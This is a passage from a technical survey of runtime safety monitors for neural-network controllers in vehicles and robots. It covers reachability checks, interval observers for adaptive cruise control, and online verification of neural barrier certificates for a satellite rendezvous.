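In simulation, 93 of 1,440 runs (6.5 per cent) ended in a collision, 53 of them with the two imitation-trained networks at 1.5 metres per second. If Musau and colleagues divided the runs evenly among controllers and speeds, about 22 per cent of the runs with these networks at that speed ended in a collision. A longer horizon eliminated these collisions in later runs. The original one-second horizon was based on how quickly the real car stops, but the simulated car had different friction.

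On the real track, none of the 80 runs ended in a collision. But the backup drove between 74 and 91 per cent of the time, so this result is mainly evidence about the backup. The track also had no cones, because the laboratory was too small.

The check was fast enough to run on the Jetson TX2. With a budget of 25 milliseconds, it took 9 to 11 milliseconds on average and overran at most 0.07 per cent of the time. In the slowest configuration, the longest check in a run averaged 31.6 milliseconds, which is over budget but within the 50-millisecond period. With a budget of 10 milliseconds, up to 1.7 per cent of checks were late.

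These times are the longest that Musau and colleagues observed on ordinary Linux, not a proven worst case. They also do not show how fast the monitor would run if it shared a computer with the network it was checking, as it would on a car with only one computer. Musau and colleagues ran the learned controllers on a separate computer, partly because the camera network needed too much of the Jetson's capacity.

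### What a held command leaves out

Many of the false alarms occur because the monitor assumes that the car holds its steering angle for a whole second. A car 25 centimetres wide in the middle of a straight track one metre wide has 37.5 centimetres of free space on each side. At 1 metre per second, holding a steering angle of 20 degrees for one second would move the car 38 centimetres sideways, so the monitor raises an alarm. But the network would issue 19 more commands during that second and could straighten the wheels with any of them. Most of the real track was less than a metre wide, whereas the simulated track was at least two metres wide everywhere. Musau and colleagues call the assumption quite conservative and name the narrow track as their main difficulty in moving from simulation to hardware.

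Assuming that the car keeps its current command can also make the check miss a danger. A car heading straight between two cones passes the check, but may turn towards one of them in the next period. The boxes are a sound over-approximation only if the command stays the same, so they may not cover the turn. The next check will detect it 50 milliseconds later, when the car has moved 5 centimetres. Whether that is early enough depends on the backup.

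The monitor could instead allow for every command the network might issue, with steering limited to 34 degrees either way. At 1 metre per second, full steering moves the car about 2 millimetres sideways in a single period, so the set of possible positions stays small. Over one second it moves the car 62 centimetres to either side, so on a track one metre wide the set would always touch a wall. A sound check that ignores the network can therefore cover only a short time, and it needs a backup manoeuvre that is safe from wherever the car ends up.

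The 2014 rule applies the network's command for one period and then follows the backup until the plant has recovered. The racing-car monitor never follows the backup, and Musau and colleagues did not verify the gap-following controller. They acknowledge that the car can enter a state from which it cannot avoid a collision.

In their model, braking at a fixed steering angle would close much of this gap, because the curve the car follows depends on the steering angle and not on the speed. If the last successful check cleared one second of driving at a fixed angle, a car that brakes at that angle stays on the cleared path, as long as it stops within the distance the check covered. The gap-following controller instead steers into space that no check has covered.

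*Safety from in-the-loop reachability for cyber-physical systems*, by Llanes, Abate and Coogan, also includes the backup in the calculation. Its monitor computes the reachable set under the backup at every moment to make sure that the plant can still get to a region known to be safe. If a command would violate this condition, the system adjusts it instead of handing over control completely.

All these methods still depend on the model of the plant. If engineers know which faults to expect, the monitor can also run the calculation for those faults. In a Vanderbilt University demonstration, the monitor projected one set for a vehicle with normal thrusters and another for the same vehicle with degraded ones.

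### RusTReach: querying the network at the centre of each box

Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, put the network back into the calculation with little extra computation. To compute each new box, their program, RusTReach, runs the network once on the state at the centre of the current box and applies the resulting command to the whole box. The predicted path can then bend as the network's commands change.

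This gives up soundness, because the calculation uses a single command and the network could issue others from elsewhere in the box. Suppose a network steers left around a pole from states on one side of a line and right from states on the other. If the box straddles the line, the calculation follows only the side that contains the centre. RusTReach also starts from a box of zero width, which assumes a perfect measurement. It can therefore predict that a path is clear but can't prove it.

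Potteiger and colleagues use the prediction to choose where the vehicle should go next. A route planner supplies a series of waypoints, and at every step the program checks five intermediate goals along the line between two of them. It predicts the next second or two of motion toward each goal, starting with the goal closest to the next waypoint, and picks the first with a clear path. Each goal gets 20 milliseconds of the 100-millisecond control period. If no path is clear, the program reports that an outside controller has to take over.

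The experiments simulated a drone with 12 state variables and a car similar to F1/10. The calculation ran on a Jetson Nano, which has four processor cores, compared with six on the TX2. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 runs that failed because of a collision, a timeout or the lack of a clear path.

| Vehicle and surroundings | Fixed obstacles, command held | Fixed obstacles, network queried | Moving obstacles, command held | Moving obstacles, network queried |
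|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, neighbourhood | 0.1 | 0 | 14.9 | 6.6 |
| Drone, narrow corridor | 53.9 | 11.8 | 98.8 | 18.3 |
| Car, neighbourhood | 2.0 | 0 | 21.5 | 4.3 |
| Car, narrow corridor | 11.1 | 4.5 | 48.3 | 5.6 |

Querying the network helped most in the corridor, where holding the command often left no goal with a clear path. This matches the results for the racing car on its narrow track. For comparison, a drone that flew straight from waypoint to waypoint without any check failed in 34 per cent of the neighbourhood runs with fixed obstacles.

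Choosing a goal for the drone took 8 to 11 milliseconds on average in the neighbourhood and up to 40 in the corridor, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of the choices missed the deadline. CORA needed 33 seconds to analyse five seconds of flight by a quadrotor with the same number of state variables. Much of that difference arises because RusTReach starts from a single state, uses a linear model of the drone and does not bound the network's output. The network is also small, with two layers of 32 neurons. A large camera network would take much longer to query for every box.

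### Several backups and a lookup on board

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, moved most of the calculation back to the time before deployment. Their wheeled robot follows a path along a pavement and must stay within one metre of it. Two quantities describe its state, the sideways distance e from the path and the error φ in its heading:

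de/dt = v sin φ, dφ/dt = ω − vκ cos φ/(1 − κe),

where v is the speed, ω the rate of turning and κ the curvature of the path.

Jäger and colleagues computed a small ellipsoid in which a backup controller provably keeps the robot close to the path, and divided the remaining states into cells. For each cell, they used Taylor models to track the robot's motion under the backup controller for 3.5 seconds. They accepted the cell if the robot stayed within one metre of the path and reached the ellipsoid. Otherwise, they split the cell and tried again, up to a fixed limit. They did this separately for many narrow ranges of curvature, because the backup recovers from different states on left and right bends. The calculation took about 100 minutes per backup controller on a laptop.

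On board, the monitor estimates a range for the curvature of the path ahead and keeps only the cells that passed for every curvature in that range. It predicts the robot's state under the current command and looks up whether that state lies in one of these cells. The untrusted controller keeps driving if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. If none could, the last backup that passed the check takes over, and it may later hand over to one that recovers faster.

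Jäger and colleagues tried 24 settings of a path-following controller and kept two as backups, one driving at 1 metre per second and one at 1.5. In simulation, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path when a backup took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one backup was available. Having both backups therefore gave the untrusted controller slightly more freedom.

The lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The longest of 81,749 checks took 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond control period but almost 150 times the average. Jäger and colleagues have not explained this gap and call for a formal timing analysis. They ran the lookup on an Intel i7 processor, so the times do not apply directly to a microcontroller.

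The main difficulty was that the equations above, which model the robot, leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. To test the monitor, Jäger and colleagues made the untrusted controller steer the wrong way. In simulations that used these equations, predicting one control period ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. With the same prediction, the real robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres.

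Predicting further ahead made the backups take over earlier. When the monitor predicted ten periods (half a second) ahead, each backup alone kept the real robot within the limit, but with both in use the robot exceeded it three times, by up to 11 centimetres. At 15 periods, the largest deviation was 0.68 metres. The safety margin on the real robot therefore rested on tests, even though the cells came from a proof. Smoothing out sensor noise when estimating the curvature can also make a sharp bend look gentler than it is and lead the monitor to use the wrong cells.

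In a final test, a neural network trained to copy a human driver steered the robot along an urban track, and the monitor predicted 12 periods ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The backups took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. Jäger and colleagues plan to include slip and motor delays in the offline calculation, so that a proof can replace the margin they now set by trial. This would add state variables, and the number of cells could grow as steeply as the simulation grid that Bak and colleagues set out to avoid.

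## Adaptive cruise control: an observer that bounds the current state

The monitors for the racing car and the pavement robot start from a measured or estimated state, but sensors usually measure only some of the quantities in a plant model. In January 2021, Xiang proposed a monitor that computes a lower and an upper bound for every state variable at every moment, including those the sensors don't measure. The bounds are designed so that the true value always lies between them.

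Xiang acknowledges that faster algorithms would reduce the computation offline methods need, but objects that these methods compute forward from an initial set without using new measurements. An observer, a standard tool of control engineering, keeps a running estimate of the plant's state and corrects it with each measurement. This takes much less computation, partly because estimating where the plant is now is easier than proving where it can go. The Turtlebot's reachability analysis also uses live measurements, starting again from a new one every time it runs.

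### Two copies of the plant model

Xiang writes the plant as

dx/dt = Ax + N, y = Cx,

where x is the list of state variables, N is the network's contribution and y is the list of measurements. The matrix A describes how the state variables affect each other, and C describes which of them, or which combinations, the sensors measure. Other non-linear terms, such as air resistance, can be added if they have known bounds.

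An ordinary observer runs a copy of this model alongside the plant. If the copy predicts a different measurement from the real one, the observer corrects the copy by the difference times a matrix L, called the gain. An interval observer runs two copies, one for the lower bound p and one for the upper bound q:

dp/dt = Ap + N_low + L₁(y − Cp),

dq/dt = Aq + N_high + L₂(y − Cq).

Two auxiliary networks compute N_low and N_high. They have the same layers, constants and activation functions as the controller, but they use the interval arithmetic from the toy steering network, so they have the same dependency problem. The method works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh (an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1) because these functions never decrease.

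### Why the true state stays between the bounds

The error of the lower bound is e = x − p. Subtracting the equation for p from the equation for x gives

de/dt = (A − L₁C)e + (N − N_low).

The last bracket is never negative, because N_low is a lower bound. If every error in e starts non-negative, the lower bound can fail only if one of them falls to zero and then below it. When an error reaches zero, its own term in the equation vanishes, so its rate of change depends only on the last bracket and the other errors, which are still non-negative. If the coefficients of those other errors are also non-negative, the rate cannot be negative and the error cannot cross zero. These coefficients are the off-diagonal entries of A − L₁C, so the design must make all of them non-negative. The same argument with L₂ covers the upper bound.

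Xiang illustrates the design with a system of two state variables:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂ + N₁, dx₂/dt = 3x₁ − 5x₂ + N₂.

The sensor measures only x₂. The network has five tanh neurons and receives x₁, x₂ and an outside input u. Xiang's gains for the lower bound are 0 for x₁ and 12.0394 for x₂, so the errors follow

de₁/dt = −2e₁ + e₂ + r₁, de₂/dt = 3e₁ − 17.04e₂ + r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the non-negative margins from the network bounds. The off-diagonal entries are 1 and 3, as required. The gains for the upper bound are 1 and 8.0044, which change these entries to 0 and 3. A gain of 2 for x₁ would make the first entry −1. With e₁ at zero, e₂ at 1 and a small r₁, the error e₁ would then become negative, and the lower bound would rise above the true state.

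In the simulation, both variables start between −1 and 1, and u is a sine wave between −10 and 10. The observer receives only these limits on u, not its value. Because the limits are so wide, the auxiliary networks initially bound N₁ between −2.92 and 0.78 and N₂ between −3.86 and 1.72, which is nearly the full output range of this network. These bounds and the gains imply that the interval for x₁ stays about 2 wide, while the interval for x₂ narrows to about 0.8. The true state stays inside both intervals. However, the sensor measures x₂ exactly, so the raw measurement gives more information about x₂ than the observer does.

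### Convergence and network size

Bounds that contain the true state can still drift too far apart to be useful. To prevent this, Xiang looks for positive weights such that the weighted sum of all errors shrinks whenever it is large. Solving a linear program gives the weights and gains before the system goes into service.

If the network receives the state itself, the condition has to allow for a feedback effect. Wider state bounds lead to wider network bounds, which widen the state bounds further. Xiang limits this effect by multiplying the layers' weight matrices together with every minus sign removed. For the two-state example this gives

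0.71 and 2.18 for N₁, 1.19 and 3.22 for N₂,

where the first number of each pair is the sensitivity to x₁ and the second to x₂. For the lower bound, the weights v₁ and v₂ must then satisfy

v₁(−2 + 0.71) + v₂(3 + 1.19) < 0,

v₁(1 + 2.18) + v₂(−17.04 + 3.22) < 0.

The values v₁ = 3.8 and v₂ = 1 satisfy both inequalities and also work for the upper bound. If all the network's weights were 1.7 times as large, the 0.71 would become about 2.06 and no gain would satisfy the first inequality, because the sensor does not measure x₁. Larger weights have a greater effect in deeper networks. For example, doubling every weight in a ten-layer network makes the products of the weights 1,024 times as large. A designer who cannot meet the condition has no proof, although the condition is stricter than necessary because a network with tanh neurons has a limited output range however large its weights are.

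The difficulty disappears if the network receives the measurements instead of the full state, as many controllers do. The monitor has the same measurements and can feed them into both auxiliary networks. The gap between N_low and N_high then depends only on any other uncertain inputs, not on the width of the state bounds. The linear program no longer includes the network's weights, so a larger network doesn't make the gains harder to design.

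The auxiliary networks have to run on board, so monitoring a large network still takes a lot of computation, although the amount grows only in proportion to the network's size. If the monitor has exact values for all the network's inputs, both auxiliary networks output the controller's actual command, so the monitor could read the command directly instead, as the racing-car monitor does.

### The cruise-control simulation

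Xiang tested the observer on a cruise-control model with the same equations as the competition benchmark. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The measurements are the car's own speed and, from radar, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. The network also receives the set speed and time gap. Xiang describes the network as 2 × 20, and a later paper that reuses it specifies one hidden layer of 20 tanh neurons and a linear output layer. The observer does not receive the acceleration command of the car ahead and uses only its bounds, −3 and 2 metres per second squared.

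In a 100-second simulation, all six quantities stayed between their bounds. This agrees with the proof, but the simulation covered only one drive, with exact measurements and a perfect model.

Xiang reports no execution times and did not run the observer on an embedded computer, but the amount of work can be estimated from the size of the network. With five inputs, 20 hidden neurons and one output, it has 120 weights, so computing both bounds takes 240 multiplications. The corrections with the gains add 36, and the plant model adds a few more. Even a simple microcontroller should manage fewer than 300 multiplications and 40 tanh evaluations well within a control period of 0.1 seconds. The number of operations is the same every time, which makes the worst-case execution time much easier to establish than for a tool that splits the problem. The offline tools needed at least 0.12 seconds on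 a server for the cruise control, but they covered five seconds of driving.

The proof assumes that the bounds change continuously, so it may not hold when a computer updates them in discrete steps. Suppose the computer updates the two-state example by adding the rate of change times a time step h. Each update then multiplies e₂ by 1 − 17.04h. If h is longer than 0.059 seconds, this factor is negative and the lower bound can jump past the true state. At a control period of 0.1 seconds, the computer would have to make several smaller updates per period or use different gains.

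### Position and acceleration in the printed model

Xiang's condition for convergence cannot hold for the cruise-control model. Imagine that both cars were ten metres further along the road. The distance between them, the difference in speed and the car's own speed would all be the same, so no measurement could reveal the change. With the state variables in the order position, speed and acceleration, first for the car ahead and then for the following car, such a shift is a multiple of

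s = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

As = 0 because position does not affect any other quantity, and Cs = 0 because adding s to the state changes no measurement. So (A − LC)s = 0 for every gain L. The condition requires that, for some positive weights v, every entry of vᵀ(A − LC) is negative. But the first and fourth entries add up to vᵀ(A − LC)s, which is zero, so they cannot both be negative, and no gain L satisfies the condition.

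The bounds are still guaranteed to contain the true state, because that guarantee depends only on the signs of the off-diagonal entries, and some gains give those entries the required signs. But the interval for absolute position may not shrink. If both lower position bounds start at least one metre below the true values, they stay at least that far below for the whole drive. Good gains use the measured speeds to keep these errors constant, while poor gains let them grow. This analysis applies to the matrices in Xiang's preprint, which preceded the 2022 version in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*.

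The flaw is easy to repair because a cruise controller does not need absolute position. Replacing the two positions with the gap gives a model with five state variables, for which there are gains that satisfy both the sign condition and the convergence condition. The repair also improves the safety result, because subtracting two positions that are each uncertain by one metre either way leaves the gap uncertain by two metres either way, although the radar measures it exactly.

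No sensor measures the acceleration of the car ahead, and under the sign condition, errors in the other variables can only increase the error in its estimate. The interval for this acceleration therefore settles at a width of at least 5 metres per second squared, the full width of the range from −3 to 2 that the observer assumed for the command.

The observer could learn more from how the speed of the car ahead changes, and a change of coordinates makes this possible. Let v be that car's speed, a its acceleration and c its command, and let the observer track z = a − 8v instead of a. Then

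dz/dt = −10z − 80v + 2c − 0.0001v².

The radar and the car's own speed together give v exactly, so only c is uncertain. The term 2c has a range of 10, and dividing that by the coefficient of z gives a final width of 1 metre per second squared, a fifth of the previous width. Xiang mentions that coordinate changes can relax the design conditions but does not use one for the cruise control.

### The present and the next five seconds

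The observer's main limitation is that it does not predict future states. At 30 metres per second, the benchmark requires a gap of 52 metres. If the gap is 53 metres and the car ahead brakes hard, the observer indicates a safe state until the gap falls below 52 metres, even if the following car can no longer slow down in time. In this noise-free model, the radar and speed measurements alone would be enough to detect when the gap becomes too short, so the observer adds little to this check.

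Running the two copies forward without measurements would turn the observer into a simple reachability analysis, and the bounds would widen quickly. If the car ahead can accelerate at anywhere between −3 and 2 metres per second squared, its speed is uncertain by 5 metres per second after one second and its position by 2.5 metres. After five seconds, its position is uncertain by 62.5 metres. Better bounds on the network would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the other driver. The competition benchmark avoids it by prescribing how the car ahead brakes.

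### Noise and a one-step warning

Xiang motivates the monitor partly by the danger of noisy measurements, but designs it as if measurements were exact. In the two-state example, a measurement of x₂ that is 0.1 too high adds 1.2 per second to the rate of change of its lower bound, which can push the bound above the true value.

Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, corrects this with an observer that works in discrete time steps and allows for noise and disturbances. If the noise in each measurement is at most n in either direction, the upper bound becomes

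q_next = (A − LC)q + N_high + Ly + |L|n + w_high,

where |L| is the gain without its minus signs and w_high is the largest possible disturbance. The lower bound subtracts the noise margin and uses the smallest disturbance. Since time now advances in steps, every entry of A − LC must be non-negative, including those on the diagonal. Lan uses the same gain for both bounds and chooses it to limit how much noise, disturbances and the network bounds widen the interval.

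For the cruise control, Lan assumes that sensors and a radio link between the cars provide all six state variables, each to within 0.001. This removes the problem with absolute position, but it requires measuring both cars' positions to within a millimetre, which ordinary satellite navigation cannot do.

The calculated gains are 1 for positions and speeds and 0.9 for accelerations. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, they cancel the diagonal of A exactly, so each new bound does not depend on the previous bound for the same quantity. The observer in effect advances the model one step from the latest measurement, much as a reachability analysis with a very short horizon would.

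The printed gains also contain an error that removes the noise margin. The proof splits L into two non-negative parts and adds them to get |L|. For the positions, Lan prints the parts as 0.5 and −0.5, which add to zero. The optimisation problem, as printed, does not require the parts to be non-negative, and it favours a small sum. The correct parts are 1 and 0, which give a margin of 0.001. The error is tiny at this noise level, but with larger noise the bounds could fail.

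Because the new bounds apply to the next time step, the monitor can use them as a warning. Lan made the car brake at 3 metres per second squared whenever the lower bound for the next gap was 5 metres or less. In the simulation, the car braked at around 21, 66 and 69 seconds and avoided the collision that occurred without the warning.

A warning 0.05 seconds ahead is enough only if the threshold leaves room to brake. With this model's delay in building up braking force, a 5-metre gap is enough if the car is closing at no more than about 4.4 metres per second and the car ahead keeps its speed. A car approaching a stationary one at 20 metres per second would crash. The rule of Bak and colleagues avoids this problem by following the backup controller until the plant has recovered, whereas Lan's threshold is fixed.

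### Faults that leave the interval

The predicted interval also lets the monitor check its assumptions. If the next measurement falls outside the interval, something must be wrong with the sensor, the plant or the model. A reachability analysis that starts afresh each time detects such a mismatch only if it also compares its previous prediction with the new measurement.

Lan added constant errors to the data from the car ahead, as a faulty sensor or an attack on the radio link might do.

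| Quantity | Errors detected | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Position, in metres | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | none |
| Speed, in metres per second | 0.12, 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Acceleration, in metres per second squared | none | 1, 2, −3 |

The thresholds follow from how much each quantity can change in one step. With an acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, the speed can rise by 0.1 metres per second in 0.05 seconds. A speed error of 0.09 metres per second can therefore pass as real acceleration, but 0.12 is too large unless the car is slowing down. The position interval is only about a centimetre wide, so a 5-centimetre error falls outside it.

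Lan attributes the missed acceleration errors to the interval for acceleration, which always ran from −3 to 2. The printed equations and gains should give a much narrower interval. Because acceleration lags behind the command, the unknown command can change it only within a range 0.5 metres per second squared wide at each step, and all three errors would lie outside that range. The simulation therefore seems to have used wider disturbance bounds than the model requires.

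With these gains, the monitor also detects a constant position error only when it first appears. The next prediction starts from the faulty measurement, so later measurements with the same error match the predictions. An error that grows by a few millimetres per step could go unnoticed even when it first appears.

### Solving the network exactly at every step

Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, replace the auxiliary networks with a method that gives the tightest possible bounds on the command. Their controller has three hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons. For each neuron, they introduce a variable σ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output f must satisfy

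f ≥ z, f ≥ 0, f ≤ σu, f ≤ z − (1 − σ)l.

These conditions force f = z when σ = 1 and f = 0 when σ = 0. An optimisation program then finds the smallest and largest commands the network can give over the whole input range. This accounts for the dependencies between neurons that interval arithmetic ignores.

In the worst case, 30 neurons allow about a billion combinations of active and inactive neurons. The program nevertheless took 0.006 seconds on average, or 6 per cent of each 0.1-second time step. The state bounds are narrow, so few neurons are likely to be undecided. Narrow input ranges made the ACAS Xu proofs thousands of times faster for the same reason. A year earlier, Lan had listed this kind of optimisation among the methods unsuitable for use during operation, but here the network was small and the range narrow. Lan and colleagues do not name the computer or report the longest computation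 time.

The exact method gave much narrower intervals for the command and for the car's own speed and acceleration. The other intervals were about the same. This time the sensors measure the car's own position and speed, the gap between the two cars and their difference in speed, which is enough to determine both cars' positions and speeds.

Tighter command bounds help to detect faults in the actuator, the device that carries out the command. Lan and colleagues added an error to the command that oscillated by up to 0.3 metres per second squared. The resulting command left the exact interval but stayed within the one from the auxiliary networks. Errors of up to 5 metres in the reported position of the car ahead, or 1 metre per second in its speed, changed the command too little for either method to detect. Comparing the measured gap with its predicted interval revealed both kinds of error.

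The monitor has the actual measurement, but it bounds the command over every measurement consistent with the predicted state. Running the network on the actual measurement would give the exact expected command and reveal smaller actuator faults. However, it would not reveal a faulty sensor, because the controller and the monitor would use the same wrong value.

### Networks that receive the full state

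Xiang's simplification does not apply when the controller's input is the full state and the monitor has only some of it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, a group that includes Xiang, developed another design for this case. They describe each activation function by the range of its slopes. For tanh, the slope of a line between any two points on the curve lies between 0 and 1, which gives

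(Δf)(Δz − Δf) ≥ 0

for any change Δz in the neuron's input and the resulting change Δf in its output. These conditions let standard methods for linear systems handle the network. The gains again depend on the network's weights, and the optimisation problem grows with every neuron. It only has to be solved once, before deployment.

Wang and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of a car keeping its lane at 30 metres per second on a bend with a 400-metre radius. The network has two hidden layers of five tanh neurons. Its four inputs are the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its heading error and the rates at which both change. The true state stayed within the observer's bounds throughout the ten-second simulation. But the four measurements determine all four state variables exactly, so the example does not show how well the observer works when part of the state is hidden. Wang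 and colleagues also report no execution times.

### Easier sign conditions, predictors and learned models

Requiring certain entries of A − LC to be non-negative rules out many otherwise good gains. *Optimal Dynamic Control of Bounded Jacobian Discrete-Time Systems via Interval Observers* (2025) avoids this requirement by treating A − LC the way interval arithmetic treats network weights. The true state then stays within the bounds for every gain, and the choice of gain affects only whether the bounds converge. However, an entry of −1 widens the interval as much as an entry of +1, so the errors of different variables never cancel.

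A change of coordinates can preserve some of that cancellation, as it did for the acceleration of the car ahead. *Systematic interval observer design for linear systems* (2024) chooses coordinates in which the sign condition holds, computes the bounds there and converts them back. Without noise or disturbances, the bounds converge to the same value. This method is for linear plants; for non-linear ones, *Optimal Interval Observers for Bounded Jacobian Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that earlier methods could not design the coordinates and the gains together.

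A system can look further ahead by combining an observer with a separate predictor. *Robust Output-Feedback MPC for Nonlinear Systems with Applications to Robotic Exploration* (2025) does this for robots that plan a path and revise it as they move. The observer uses measurements to bound the robot's present state, and the predictor bounds the states that follow. The predicted bounds give a safety monitor the information it needs about the future, but there are no future measurements to correct them.

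All these observers need a model of the plant. *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) relaxes this requirement by using neural networks to learn an unknown part of the plant while it operates. Several sensing stations each compute lower and upper bounds on the state. The method assumes that the state stays within a region chosen in advance, and relies on the controller to keep it there. A safety monitor built this way would need separate evidence for that assumption, because controller failure is one of the things it has to detect.

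## A satellite rendezvous: checking a learned safety certificate in flight

An observer can bound the gap between two cars without showing whether the car behind can still brake in time. A control barrier function fills this gap. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x, and three conditions turn that number into a proof of safety:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
2. B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
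3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, the plant has a permitted command for which dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(B) = 0.5B. The third condition limits how fast B can fall, and that limit shrinks to zero as B does. A controller that always chooses a command that meets this condition keeps the plant in the region where B ≥ 0. Engineers call a function like B a certificate.

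Suppose a vehicle must keep its distance d from a wall at or above 1 metre, and the controller sets the approach speed u directly. With B = d − 1, the rate of change of B is −u, and the third condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(d − 1). The vehicle may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 5 metres away and up to 0.5 from 2 metres away, and it must stop at 1 metre. If a neural network commands 3 metres per second at a distance of 5 metres, a safety filter can lower the command to 2, the nearest value that satisfies the condition.

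*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this filter as the easy part. Finding a valid function when the commands have limits is harder. Suppose the vehicle can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared. At a distance of 2 metres and a speed of 4 metres per second, d − 1 is still positive, but the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop. A valid certificate has to include the stopping distance, for example B = d − 1 − v²/4, where v is the speed. At 4 metres per second, this B is negative at any distance below 5 metres. On the boundary, where B = 0, full braking keeps B constant.

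### Why a learned certificate needs its own proof

Most plants have no simple formula like v²/4. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues explain in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) that the classical search method generally works only if the plant's equations and the certificate are polynomials. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to compute B. The training penalises violations of the three conditions at sampled states, but the network may still violate them between samples, so it is only a candidate certificate until someone has checked the conditions everywhere.

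The amount of checking grows steeply with the number of state variables, as it does with the grids of simulated states for a backup controller. Methods that avoid grids face similar growth. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) verifies certificates made of ReLU neurons, which divide the state space into pieces where B is a linear function. The most important pieces lie along the boundary B = 0. With layers of 8 neurons, a certificate for an aircraft model with three state variables had 26 boundary pieces, and one for a spacecraft with six had 2,868.

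Training can reduce the number of boundary pieces. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty that favours similar patterns of active neurons along the boundary. For a spacecraft certificate with four layers, the penalty cut the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the safe region. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) goes further by training on whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid as soon as training converges.

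Offline verification has also become much faster. dReal, a general-purpose solver, ran for more than three hours on an aircraft certificate that SEEV verified in 0.41 seconds. Vertovec and colleagues compute linear bounds on both the certificate and its slopes. They tested their method on certificates for different systems, all with two layers of 64 neurons, using an older desktop processor and a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. It took 1.66 seconds on the easiest system and 2,147 seconds on the hardest, where it had to examine three million regions.

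### Checking only the states ahead

In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) propose checking the certificate during operation, and only for states the system may reach next. A flight visits a tiny part of a six-dimensional state space, so most of an offline proof covers states the spacecraft will never reach.

Their monitor treats the controller as a black box and uses only the limits on its commands. At each control step it does the following:

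1. Starting from the measured state, it computes a set that contains every state the plant can reach within the lookahead. If this set stays clear of the unsafe states, the check is complete.
2. If the set touches an unsafe state, the monitor searches along the line from the current state to that unsafe state until it finds a point on the boundary of the certificate, where B = 0.
3. It verifies the linear piece that contains this point, and then the neighbouring pieces, whose patterns differ by one neuron. It continues until it has covered the part of the boundary within reach.
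4. If any piece violates the conditions, the monitor raises an alarm and can trigger a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

On the racing car's narrow track, a reachable set that allowed for every command would soon have touched a wall. The certificate helps here because a plant that can reach an unsafe state does not have to enter it.

Henzinger and colleagues also allow for the time the check takes, much as in the Turtlebot calculation. If the monitor receives a measurement every ε seconds, finishes each check before the next measurement and must leave h seconds for the fail-safe, it has to check 2ε + h seconds ahead. The vehicle in the example needs two seconds to stop from 4 metres per second, so with a measurement every 0.1 seconds, its monitor would have to check 2.2 seconds ahead. The proof also assumes that the first ε + h seconds have been verified separately before the start.

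If a check takes longer than ε, the monitor can start a new check on another processor core at every step and look further ahead to compensate for the delay. It still reacts late to an obstacle that appears suddenly.

Henzinger and colleagues describe their method as the first to formally verify certificates while a neural controller is operating. Part of the idea appeared earlier in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024), which generated and validated neural certificates online. That method uses a second network to produce a new certificate for the current situation, whereas Henzinger and colleagues check one fixed certificate piece by piece.

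### One linear piece at a time

The vehicle and the wall can show why ReLU pieces make the check cheap. Let a network with two ReLU neurons compute

B = d − 1 − ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 2)

for speeds between 0 and 4 metres per second. Below 2 metres per second, only the first neuron is active and B = d − 1 − v. Under full braking, B then changes at the rate 2 − v, which is never negative in this piece. Above 2 metres per second, B = d + 1 − 2v, and the rate is 4 − v, which is never negative there either. Because each rate is linear in v, checking the highest speed in each piece is enough.

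The certificate is valid but cautious. At 4 metres per second it requires a distance of 7 metres, although 5 would be enough.

Suppose training had given the second neuron a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. Above 2 metres per second, the rate under full braking would be 3 − v, which is negative at speeds above 3 metres per second, so an offline verifier would reject the certificate. But a monitor on a vehicle that cannot exceed 2 metres per second within the lookahead would check only the first piece and find no violation.

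The faulty piece is also harmless in this case. At 4 metres per second, the faulty certificate requires 6 metres, which is still more than the vehicle needs to stop. An alarm would correctly report a violated condition, even though the vehicle could stop in time.

In a larger network, each piece is a region bounded by flat faces, with at most one linear inequality per neuron. Where pieces meet, the verifier must also check that the plant moves into a piece where the condition holds. If the plant's equations are linear too, as in simplified models of orbital flight, Zhang and colleagues can quickly check the inside of a piece with a linear program. For a plant with nonlinear dynamics, the verifier needs a harder optimisation or additional bounds.

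### The rendezvous experiment

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. The approaching satellite, called the chaser, has to stay within a region in line of sight of its target. Six state variables describe the chaser's position and velocity relative to the target, and three commands set its thrust, one for each axis. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The task is related to the docking benchmark that no tool solved in the 2026 competition, but its model and safety requirement are different.

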